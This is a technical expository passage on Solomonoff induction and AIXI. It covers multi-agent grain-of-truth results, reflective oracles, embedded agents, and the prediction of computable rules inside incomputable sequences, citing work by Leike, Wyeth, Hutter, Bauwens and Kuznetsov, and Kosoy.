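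The weights may never settle if two hypotheses are equally close to the true environment. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two hypotheses give heads probability 1/3 and 2/3. Each head doubles the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first, and each tail halves it. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so one hypothesis has about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the other. But with probability one, the numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often, and the hypothesis with more weight keeps changing. The mixture's forecast therefore swings between about 1/3 and about 2/3 and is rarely close to 1/2, although an equal average of the two hypotheses would give exactly 1/2.

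M avoids this problem because its class includes the fair coin. When the bias is incomputable, however, M keeps shifting weight from one computable bias to closer ones. If the bias begins 0.3179, a coin with a bias of 0.3 fits well for the first hundred tosses, when the data fix the bias only to within about 0.05. After a million tosses, they fix it to within about 0.0005, and 0.3 has lost nearly all its weight to closer values such as 0.318, which will lose theirs in turn. But for almost every bias, Laplace's rule always keeps at least some fixed positive share of the weight, because M's probability for the tosses never exceeds that of Laplace's rule by more than some constant factor.

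When the sequence to predict is the list of which programs halt, no single program can keep the largest weight forever. Every program that writes a definite sequence must eventually stop or get a bit wrong, because otherwise it would compute the list, which no program can do. Its weight then falls to zero, and programs that encode the number of halting programs up to a later point in the list take its place.

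The fair-coin hypothesis does much better on the digits of Ω and on the sequence that contradicts M. After n bits x, its posterior weight is w × 2⁻ⁿ ÷ M(x), where w is its prior weight. On Ω, M(x) is at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ, so this weight never falls below some positive level. On the contradicting sequence, M(x) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the weight never falls below w, even though a fixed rule determines every bit.

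## Worlds that contain the predictor or its equals

To generate a sequence that contradicts every guess M makes, a process must be able to calculate M's forecasts, so its world in effect contains a copy of the predictor. This could also happen without an adversary, for example if two traders both used M to predict prices that their own trades affect, or if two AIXI agents played a game. Each one's environment would then include the other and fall outside the hypothesis class.

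### Two AIXI agents playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails in every round. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. Suppose both are AIXI agents, which choose the actions with the highest expected reward under their mixtures. For the mismatcher, the matcher is part of the environment.

If this environment were in the mismatcher's class, a program could calculate the matcher's replies to any sequence of moves. AIXI doesn't randomise if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each possible move has probability zero or one. A program that approximates these probabilities from below can therefore output a move as soon as its approximation for that move exceeds 1/2.

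But no such program can exist. If it did, we could use it to build an opponent that calculates the matcher's next move and shows the other side, but switches to heads forever if the matcher ever departs from the calculated move. This opponent is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the matcher's mixture. The matcher loses every round against it, so AIXI's estimate of its own future reward must approach zero. But the matcher could win every later round by departing once and then playing heads forever. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI's estimate for the best plan is therefore always at least w, which contradicts its approaching zero.

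Each agent therefore faces an environment outside its own class. The agents may still play well, but the convergence theorems don't apply to them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two equally powerful agents can't both meet that requirement when each is part of the other's environment.

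Adding a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because the hypothesis class then expands to include environments that use the oracle, and Putnam's argument applies again. Kusum notes that the same happens with every deterministic oracle.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists had already studied this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and act optimally given their beliefs about each other. They proved that if every player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth is the condition w(μ) > 0 again, with the other players' actual strategies as part of the environment μ.

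The condition is hard to meet because the class of strategies must contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class. One small class meets it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player always scores higher in the current round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If a player is nearly sure that the other will first defect in round 10, the best reply is to defect from round 9, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best replies are outside the class.

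The class of all computable strategies fails because the best replies to a mixture over it aren't computable. The class of all strategies doesn't work either, because it is uncountable and a mixture can't give every strategy in it positive weight. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025) write that it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class that works.

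### What a reflective oracle answers

The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Like the halting oracle, it is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, but its answers may be random, and the machines may use the oracle themselves.

A hypothesis is now a machine that reads the history so far and then either outputs the next bit or runs forever. The machine may flip coins and query the oracle as it runs. Each query is a question of whether a machine T outputs 1 after a history x with probability above a fraction p.

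The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In all other cases it may answer either way, or at random. For a machine that always halts, the only such case is when the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

This exception blocks the diagonal argument. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the rules require the oracle to always answer no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 1/2, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is where the oracle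 may randomise. If the machine's query used 0.3 in place of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

As the oracle's probability of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, this machine's probability of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0. It must therefore equal 1/2 at some point, and there the oracle's answer is consistent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once, even when the machines query the oracle about each other in loops.

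Leike and colleagues then found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. Their algorithm numbers all the queries. At stage k, it chooses a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in those queries for k steps and checks whether the table already breaks a rule. If every extension of the current table breaks a rule, the algorithm goes back and tries a different table. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, so each entry eventually settles.

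The limit-computable reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to a query about the machine itself, and then output the opposite of the more likely answer. Since that output would be certain, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

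### How the oracle turns semimeasures into measures

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. For any p between 0.5 and 0.8, the rules allow the oracle to give either answer. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the oracle has a single cutoff q in this range. It answers yes when p is below q and no when p is above q, and may randomise only at q itself. We can then treat q as the machine's forecast for a 1 and 1 − q as its forecast for a 0. These sum to one, so the oracle has distributed the missing 0.3 between the two bits, which is called completing the semimeasure. A machine that always halts keeps its original probabilities.

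We can find q by repeatedly halving the range. If q = 0.6, the first four queries give the following results.

| Value of p | Answer | Range that contains q |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | 1/2 to 1 |
| 3/4 | no | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 5/8 | no | 1/2 to 5/8 |
| 9/16 | yes | 9/16 to 5/8 |

If p equals q, the answer may be random, but either answer works because q is an endpoint of both halves. A machine with the oracle can therefore calculate completed forecasts to any accuracy. In this example, Solomonoff's normalisation would give a 1 a probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The oracle doesn't have to preserve the ratio of the two forecasts, so its q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

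Completion also solves the problem of listing the hypotheses. After completion, even a machine that gets stuck defines a measure, so a list of all the machines is also a list of measures, including every computable measure.

This class contains its own mixture. With weights such as 1/(i(i+1)), a machine with the oracle can calculate the mixture's forecasts to any accuracy and output each bit with the right probability. The weights 2^(−K(i)) are harder to use because a program can only approximate them from below. A forecast is a ratio, so its estimate can fall when the estimate of the divisor rises. Wyeth and colleagues build a machine that queries the oracle about itself to get its own completed probability for the string so far, then uses that as the divisor, so its estimates of the ratio only rise. For every string, the machine's completed probability is at least as large as the weighted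 sum, so it dominates the whole class.

Putnam's construction no longer produces a contradiction. A machine can still query whether this mixture's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2 and write the less likely bit. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the machine's bit is certain and the mixture gives it a probability below 1/2, so the mixture's log-loss exceeds the machine's by more than 1 bit. But if the machine has weight 2⁻²⁰, dominance limits the total excess to 20 bits, so there are at most 20 such rounds on average. In all other rounds, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random.

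If the oracle is limit-computable, every measure in the class is limit-computable too. Unlike the class of all limit-computable measures, this smaller class has a member that dominates every measure in it.

### Agents that can model each other

An agent also needs to find the best action. If two actions have equal values, comparing them by calculating each value ever more precisely could go on forever. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2, where V(a) and V(b) are the values of actions a and b, between 0 and 1. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, this probability is 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, and takes action a if the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

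A machine with the oracle can therefore follow the optimal policy for any environment in the class, including the mixture. If we combine a computable game with several such agents, the environment each agent faces is also in the class, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, even if the agents have different priors.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that if two such agents play matching pennies, know the rules and care mostly about the next reward, their play approaches the game's only equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time. If the matcher's forecast for heads stayed above 1/2, it would always show heads, and the mismatcher would learn this and always show tails, making the forecast wrong. The agents can predict each other only if their forecasts make them indifferent between heads, tails and any mix of the two, and the oracle then breaks the ties. According to Wyeth and colleagues,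 the 2016 paper focused on games with unknown rules and didn't fully prove Kalai and Lehrer's case.

A grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that agents play well when they must also learn the rules. In an example from the 2016 paper, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The mismatcher could also win them all, by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither ever changes its policy if each agent's prior leads it to expect zero reward forever after any departure from that policy.

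Thompson sampling avoids this trap because it makes the agents explore. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, such an agent's policy comes within any given distance of the best reply with probability approaching one. The agents can start without knowing that other players exist. But they may never learn good replies to moves that nobody makes, so the result is weaker than an equilibrium that covers every possible course of the game.

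These results are compatible with John Nachbar's earlier proof that no class of strategies can meet a certain list of conditions in games like matching pennies, because the reflective class violates one of the conditions. That condition requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class, which always picks actions that the randomised strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the next move of machine number t and makes the other move. No deterministic strategy in the class can be its counterpart, because each has some number t and in round t picks a move that the querying strategy is certain not to make.

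Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. In matching pennies, the two actions then have exactly equal values with probability zero, so rational players don't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class allows only countably many games, and that the oracle can adjust the forecasts until the values are equal. For example, if matching on heads pays 0.9 and matching on tails pays 1, the matcher is indifferent when it expects heads with probability 10/19. But if no machine with the oracle can calculate the payoffs, the game is outside the class and the reply doesn't apply.

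### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs and never predicts them. But a physical agent is part of its world, and the laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions. The simplest way to represent this is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call an agent that does this "joint AIXI".

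In joint AIXI, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose hypothesis A gives probability 0.9 to each action the agent takes and 0.5 to each percept it receives, while hypothesis B gives 0.5 to each action and 0.8 to each percept. A gains on B in every round, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 is more than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, even though A predicts the percepts less well. In AIXI's own mixture, only the percept probabilities would affect the weights, so B would gain on A.

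The agent's actions also needn't come from any hypothesis in the class, because choosing them is harder than calculating any of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions. Even in an environment where each percept copies the last action, some action sequences prevent joint AIXI's forecasts from ever converging to the copying rule. The probability that joint AIXI gives to the percepts so far, given the actions, falls towards zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying environment has positive weight.

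With Solomonoff's normalisation, joint AIXI's forecasts become correct in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself, so their existence doesn't prove that it fails in practice.

With a reflective oracle, the agent's actions can come from a hypothesis in the class, so there is no need to treat them as adversarial. Meulemans and colleagues use this to build embedded agents, whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about similar agents. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent assigns probability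 0.9 to the copy making the same choice, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's move as independent of its own always expects more from defecting.

A prior that favours short programs encourages this reasoning. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only a few more bits, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under every Solomonoff prior, some agents and environments are correlated to an arbitrarily high degree.

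They also introduce a second type of oracle, which answers queries only about the mixture's forecasts. This oracle leaves the missing probability out of the mixture instead of distributing it arbitrarily. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so no agent can plan infinitely far ahead.

With either oracle, the class includes universes that contain such agents. The agents' predictions of what actually happens become accurate, and their actions approach the best ones given their beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions the agents never take.

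With the second oracle, this result requires the agents to plan further and further ahead over time. Elliot Catt and colleagues had hoped in 2023 that a fixed depth would be enough. Their agent, Self-AIXI, plans one step and assumes that it will then follow its own predicted policy. They reasoned that once it had learned to predict its one-step planning, one more step would give it two-step planning, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this approach can fail for any fixed number of steps. They construct a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never approaches the best policy under its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

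### The choice of oracle

The multi-agent theorems require all the agents to use the same reflective oracle, but many such oracles exist. Suppose two drivers each ask the oracle which side of the road the other will take, and then take that side. An oracle that predicts left for both is consistent, and so is one that predicts right for both. Drivers with different oracles could crash when they first meet. They would soon learn each other's habits, because always driving on the same side is a computable policy. But a more complex policy that is computable with one oracle may not be computable with another.

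The choice of reflective oracle affects which worlds the assumption covers. For a machine that never halts, the oracle can distribute the probability in any way. Wyeth and colleagues show that every measure, even an incomputable one, is therefore in the class of some reflective oracle, although no single oracle's class contains them all. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, but suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself and a computable world can use any reflective oracle.

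The class also includes worlds that contain the predictor's equals but leaves out those that contain more powerful predictors. Someone with a halting oracle can calculate the forecasts of a limit-computable reflective predictor and use Putnam's construction to produce a sequence that the predictor never learns, so that sequence must be outside the predictor's class.

No ordinary computer can supply a reflective oracle. A program can approximate a limit-computable one, but an agent that stops the approximation after a computable number of steps has a computable policy, which a computable opponent can calculate. Wyeth and Hutter still consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embedded agency, partly because it can be approximated in this way, which nobody has shown for AIXI itself. They think the reflective version's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited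 computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

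## Learning a computable rule inside an incomputable sequence

A sequence can obey a simple rule at some positions while its other bits follow no computable law. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 11 00 00 11 00, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) pointed out that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits correctly, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would.

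Classification problems have the same structure. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) imagine a stream that alternates between pictures of characters and the characters' codes. A fairly simple program may be able to compute each code from its picture, but the pictures needn't come from a simple distribution, or even a computable one.

If the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin, the whole sequence comes from a computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem applies. The problem is harder when no computable measure generates the odd bits. M's class still contains a hypothesis that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and the even bits as copies of them. By dominance, M's log-loss on the first n pairs is therefore at most n + c bits, whatever the odd bits are. But this bounds only the total, so M's loss could be below n bits on the odd bits and correspondingly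 larger on the even ones.

A mixture of two hypotheses shows how this could happen. The first is coin-and-copy, and the second has all the odd bits stored in it. Each odd bit doubles the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first. In every fifth pair, the second hypothesis gives the correct even bit a probability of only 1/10, which divides its relative weight by ten. Its relative weight therefore grows by a factor of 32/10 = 3.2 every five pairs. It eventually has nearly all the weight, and from then on the mixture gives the correct even bit a probability of about 1/10 in every fifth pair. Levin's class can't contain the second hypothesis if the odd bits are incomputable, but it might contain something similar.

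### Why normalised M learns the rule

Lattimore and colleagues consider any rule that a program can apply. Given the bits so far, the program always halts and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They prove that if the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that normalised M assigns to those bits approaches 1.

The proof uses the strings that first break the rule at their last bit. For repeated bits, these include 01, 10, 0001 and 1110. None of them is the beginning of another, because a string can break the rule for the first time only once. M's probabilities for these strings therefore sum to at most one, and a program can approximate them from below. By the coding theorem, M(y) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)) for each such string y.

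Let x be the actual sequence up to and including some bit that the rule predicts correctly, and let y be x with its last bit flipped. K(x) and K(y) differ by at most a constant, because a program for one needs only a short addition to print the other. The probability that normalised M gives the wrong bit is at most M(y)/M(x), so it is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x))/M(x).

The remaining step is to show that this ratio approaches zero. The numerator is roughly the probability that coin flips produce a program that prints exactly x and halts, while M(x) also counts programs that keep writing after x. If x is a run of n zeros, then as n grows, 2^(−K(x)) shrinks to zero while M(x) stays above a fixed positive number. Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished 2010 lemma by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which states that the ratio approaches zero along every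 infinite sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof of the lemma, but their results imply it.

The rule's program needs to halt only on beginnings of the actual sequence. For example, a sequence could list programs that each print something, and follow each program with the first bit of its output. Running the latest program always gives the next bit of this sequence, but on other sequences the program could run forever. The proof doesn't work for a rule that abstains by never halting, such as "run program i, and predict a 1 if it halts" on the sequence whose i-th bit is 1 exactly when program i halts. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for such rules.

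### How M fails without normalisation

Without normalisation, M's forecasts for the even bits can stay below 1 because the missing probability doesn't disappear. To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues first build a string z after which M assigns very little probability to either possible next bit.

The procedure starts with a number n and the empty string z. It approximates M from below until the estimate for z0 or z1 exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, then adds the other bit to z and repeats. Each step leaves behind a branch with more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After the last step, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2⁻ⁿ.

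M(z) is much larger, at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because a program that contains n can carry out the same process and write z as it goes. For n = 100, writing each of the seven binary digits twice and adding 01 takes 16 bits, so K(n) is at most 16 bits plus a constant. The probabilities M assigns to 0 and 1 after z therefore sum to at most 2^(−83+c). Nearly all of M(z) comes from programs that will never write another bit, such as the one that built z and keeps running without any estimate crossing the threshold.

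Lattimore and colleagues then join infinitely many such strings. For each new string, they take n large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings on M's forecasts. Finally, they write every bit twice. For each program that writes a string and stops, there is another that writes every bit twice but waits for the next bit before writing the second copy of the latest one, so if the first program stops, the second stops halfway through a pair. These second programs keep at least a fixed fraction of the original programs' weight, so the missing probability stays above some positive level at infinitely many even positions.

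The probability M assigns to the wrong bit still approaches zero, because it is never larger than the normalised probability. The probability M assigns to the correct bit never falls below a fixed positive number. Someone who always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M will therefore get every even bit right from some point on.

This proof defines M through a universal monotone machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure also occurs for some, but not all, other semimeasures that dominate Levin's class.

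### Errors with an infinite sum

Lattimore and colleagues left open how quickly normalised M learns a rule. They asked whether the probabilities it assigns to the wrong bit, summed over the positions the rule predicts, total at most a constant times the rule's complexity.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum can be infinite, even for repeated bits. The errors approach zero, but so do the terms of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose sum is also infinite. In their example, the sum over the first N bits is at least a constant times log N/log log N for infinitely many N. Guessing each bit at random with M's probabilities would give an infinite expected number of wrong guesses on the even bits, although wrong guesses would become increasingly rare.

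But if we raise each error to any power above one, the sum is finite. The table gives the bounds for squared errors, omitting constant factors in the last two rows.

| What a program of k bits calculates | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | at most about k ln 2 | at most about k ln 2 |
| A rule for some of the bits | can be infinite | at most k⁴ × 2²ᵏ |
| A yes-or-no classifier with a time limit | can be infinite | at most k³ (log₂ k)⁴ |

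For k = 100, these bounds on the squared errors are about 69, 10⁶⁸ and 2 × 10⁹. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound for general rules can be improved to a polynomial one.

The errors on the even bits have a finite sum if the odd bits are the digits of Ω. Because of the coin-and-copy hypothesis, M's probability for the first n pairs is at least a constant times 2⁻ⁿ, so its error on the nth even bit is at most a constant times 2^(n−K), where K is the complexity of the first n digits. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes*, cite a lemma by Joseph Miller and Liang Yu that the terms 2^(n−K) have a finite sum for every random sequence. Odd bits that cause an infinite sum of errors must be partly predictable. M's total log-loss exceeds that of coin-and-copy by at most a constant, so if its loss on the even bits grows without limit, its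 loss on the odd bits must fall below a coin's by an amount that also grows without limit.

### The game behind the bounds

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove these results with a two-player game from Andreev and Kumok's paper. Alice places weights totaling at most 1 on binary strings. Bob sends one unit of flow into the empty string and divides it among longer strings, so that for any string x, the flows through x0 and x1 sum to at most the flow through x. The players take turns, and Alice can only increase her weights and Bob his flows. Alice wins if the ratios of weight to flow along some path add up to more than a target.

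Alice's weight on x represents the probability of reaching x and then breaking the rule, and Bob's flow represents the probability of reaching x. Alice's weight divided by Bob's flow corresponds to M's error after x.

If Alice had to place all her weights at once, Bob could keep every sum at or below 1 by dividing the flow in proportion to the weights further down, but she can place some and wait for his reply before placing more. Suppose the target is 1 and she starts by placing 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob must send at least 1/2 through 0, or the two ratios will add up to more than 1.

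If Bob sends more than 1/2 through 0, less than 1/2 is left for the string 1, so Alice places her remaining 1/2 there and wins. If he sends exactly 1/2 through 0, he must send all of it on to 00. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can still raise the flow through 0 to 1, but at most 1/2 of it can go through 01, so the sum along this path is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

On larger trees, Alice can exceed any target. To apply this to M, we let Bob's moves be the rising estimates of M. Alice's strategy is computable, so her weights define a hypothesis in Levin's class. M dominates this hypothesis, which means that M's errors are at least a constant times her ratios. The sum of M's errors is therefore also infinite on some sequence.

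But Bob can limit the number of large ratios. Suppose he wants fewer than 100 strings on any path to have a ratio above 1/100. Whenever a path has 100 such strings, he sends just enough extra flow down it to lower one of the ratios to 1/100. An extra flow of δ offsets δ/100 of Alice's weight at each of the 100 strings, or δ in total. She has only one unit of weight, so he never needs more than one unit of flow. Bob can follow this strategy for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at once, if he allows somewhat more strings at each. The sum of the ratios, each raised to the same power above one, is then finite.

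For this bound, Alice's moves are M's estimates, and Bob's flow is the hypothesis dominated by M. His flow depends on the rule, so its weight is only about 2⁻ᵏ, and M's errors can be about 2ᵏ times his ratios. With time-limited classifiers, Bob can play against all programs of up to k bits at once, so his flow depends only on k. This is possible because a program can list these classifiers by cutting off any that take too long.

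### A sunrise that M expects to fail someday

As with the black ravens, the probability M assigns to a run of 0s continuing forever approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this can fail if other bits come between the 0s. If each even bit is 0 when the sun rises that day, then for some choice of odd bits, the product of the probabilities M assigns to each future sunrise is zero, no matter how many sunrises have already been observed.

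The probability M assigns to a failure on the next day still approaches zero. If that probability were 1/n on day n, for example, the probability of a sunrise every day from day 1,001 to day 1,000,000 would be 1,000/1,000,000, or 1/1,000. It would approach zero as the period grew longer.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who predict as M does. The first sees only the sunrises and some random bits. The second also gets a daily message from a black box with no claimed connection to the sun. The first becomes confident that the sun will always rise, while the second may become sure that it will someday fail to rise, without ever being very worried about the next day.

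For this to hold, the messages must be incomputable, and every computable measure gives the set of such message sequences probability zero. The second person's pessimism also applies only along one particular sequence of messages, which isn't known in advance.

The problem disappears if M treats the odd bits as inputs, as AIXI treats its actions. M then doesn't predict them, so gains there can't offset losses on the even bits. For a classifier of k bits, the errors sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even without normalisation or a time limit. But this approach requires knowing in advance which bits to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that it doesn't work for someone worried about several possible catastrophes that involve overlapping parts of the data.

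### Models that fix only some probabilities

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) studies hypotheses that leave some probabilities open. An incomplete model is a set of probability measures that contains every weighted average of its members. For a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, the model contains every measure that gives these matches probability 1.

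In another of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value has a probability of at least 0.1 in every round. This model covers any process we observe through a sensor that reports a random value three times in ten.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability one, any model on the list that the true environment belongs to. This holds even if the environment chooses its unrestricted bits in response to the forecasts. The guarantee is strongest for the near future. When bits come in matching pairs, for any fixed k, the probability the forecaster assigns to a match in the pair k places ahead approaches 1.

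The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each model has gamblers who bet against the forecaster when its forecasts fall outside the model, and they expect to profit if the model is true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the forecaster can set prices at which the gamblers as a group never make a net profit. Each gambler can also lose only a limited amount, so none can win without limit. If a model is true, the forecasts must approach it, since its gamblers would otherwise keep winning.

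### Copying the predictor where the rule is silent

Kosoy's theorem doesn't show that Solomonoff's predictor has this property. Kusum proves a similar result for the mixture predictor that uses a reflective oracle, and the proof needs little more than dominance.

If each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, we can construct a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast for each odd bit and gives probability 1 to the repeat. A machine with the oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any accuracy, so this hypothesis is in the class. If the rule takes K bits to describe, the predictor's log-loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K + C bits on every sequence, where C is a constant.

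The predictor and the hypothesis make identical forecasts for the odd bits, so their losses there cancel, and the predictor can't offset losses on the even bits with gains on the odd ones. The hypothesis has no loss on the even bits, so the predictor's total log-loss on them is at most K + C bits.

If K = 100, this is about 69 nats, ignoring C. An error of e adds at least e nats to the loss, so the errors sum to at most 69, whereas M's errors can sum to infinity. The reflective predictor also avoids the sunrise problem. Its total loss is finite, so the remaining loss approaches zero, and the product of the probabilities it assigns to all future sunrises approaches 1.

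This proof doesn't work for M, because M's forecasts are only limit-computable and a hypothesis that copies them need not be in Levin's class.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that only set lower and upper limits on a probability. The comparison hypothesis then moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted range is 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.6, and a forecast of 0.5 stays the same. Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the expected log-loss by at least 0.0226 nats for any true probability in the range. Since dominance limits the total reduction, forecasts this far outside the range can't continue forever.

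The expected sum of the squared distances from the permitted range is at most ½(K + C) ln 2. This is the same kind of bound as in Solomonoff's theorem, except that K measures only the complexity of the limits. Kusum extends the result to events that depend on the next m bits, with a bound that grows slightly faster than m.

The method also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one outside its class. Suppose it repeatedly gives a probability of about 0.7 to the next bit being 1, but only 60% of those bits are 1s. A hypothesis that changes these forecasts to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged would gain an average of about 0.0226 nats per changed forecast. If the hypothesis took 100 bits to describe, its total gain would reach the limit of 69 nats after about 3,070 such forecasts, so the mismatch can't last.

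A random rule is one whose lower and upper limits are equal. For example, the even bits might be tosses of a coin with a known computable bias, while the odd bits follow no computable law. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor's forecasts approach the rule's probabilities with probability one.

This is still an open question for ordinary M, even with normalisation. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* gives a simple case, in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses and an adversary who sees all the earlier bits, but none of the later ones, chooses the even bits in an incomputable way. Nobody has proved that M's forecasts for the coin tosses must approach 1/2. The 2011 proof doesn't apply, because it relies on strings that break the rule, and no string of coin tosses breaks the rule that the coin is fair. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bounds don't apply either, because they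 cover only deterministic rules.

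## Whether the real world meets the assumption, and whether it has to

Solomonoff's error bound requires the data to come from a computable measure. One defense of this requirement is that the real world is computable. The other is that the world doesn't have to be computable, because people and machines can only use computable methods of prediction, and M does nearly as well as any of them in every world.

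### The case for a computable world

The first defence relies mainly on existing physical theories. In *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov and Hutter (2005) write that M predicts well wherever a computable probability distribution can model the data, and that "all physical theories are of this sort". According to *Universal Intelligence* (2007), there is no evidence that a Turing machine couldn't simulate the universe in the sense of calculating its probabilities.

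Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church–Turing thesis to argue that computable measures cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. But the original thesis is about what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, and *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* treats it as independent of what physical processes can do. Their argument needs a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which here means that a program can calculate the probabilities of everything that happens in nature. Schervish's remark that nature may not share the statisticians' limits is a reason to doubt the physical thesis, even for someone who accepts the original one.

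In *Computability and Physical Theories*, Geroch and Hartle (2018) call a number measurable in a theory if a technician could start from raw materials and obtain it to any requested accuracy by following finite instructions. Every computable number is measurable, because the instructions could be to build a computer and run a program that computes the number. They then ask whether every measurable number that a theory predicts is computable.

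They argue that familiar theories meet the assumption. One of their examples is a system whose state x changes at the rate 5(x² − t²) sin(xt). A program can solve this equation numerically to any accuracy, so the predictions are computable. If an incomputable number replaced the 5, the predictions would be incomputable.

### Exact constants and starting conditions

Physics does contain constants whose exact values nobody knows. The standard model of particle physics has about 20 that we can learn only by experiment. Geroch and Hartle point out that if a theory doesn't give a value for such a constant, we can't ask whether the theory's value is computable. But the data depend on the constant's value in nature, which, like the bias of a coin, may well be incomputable.

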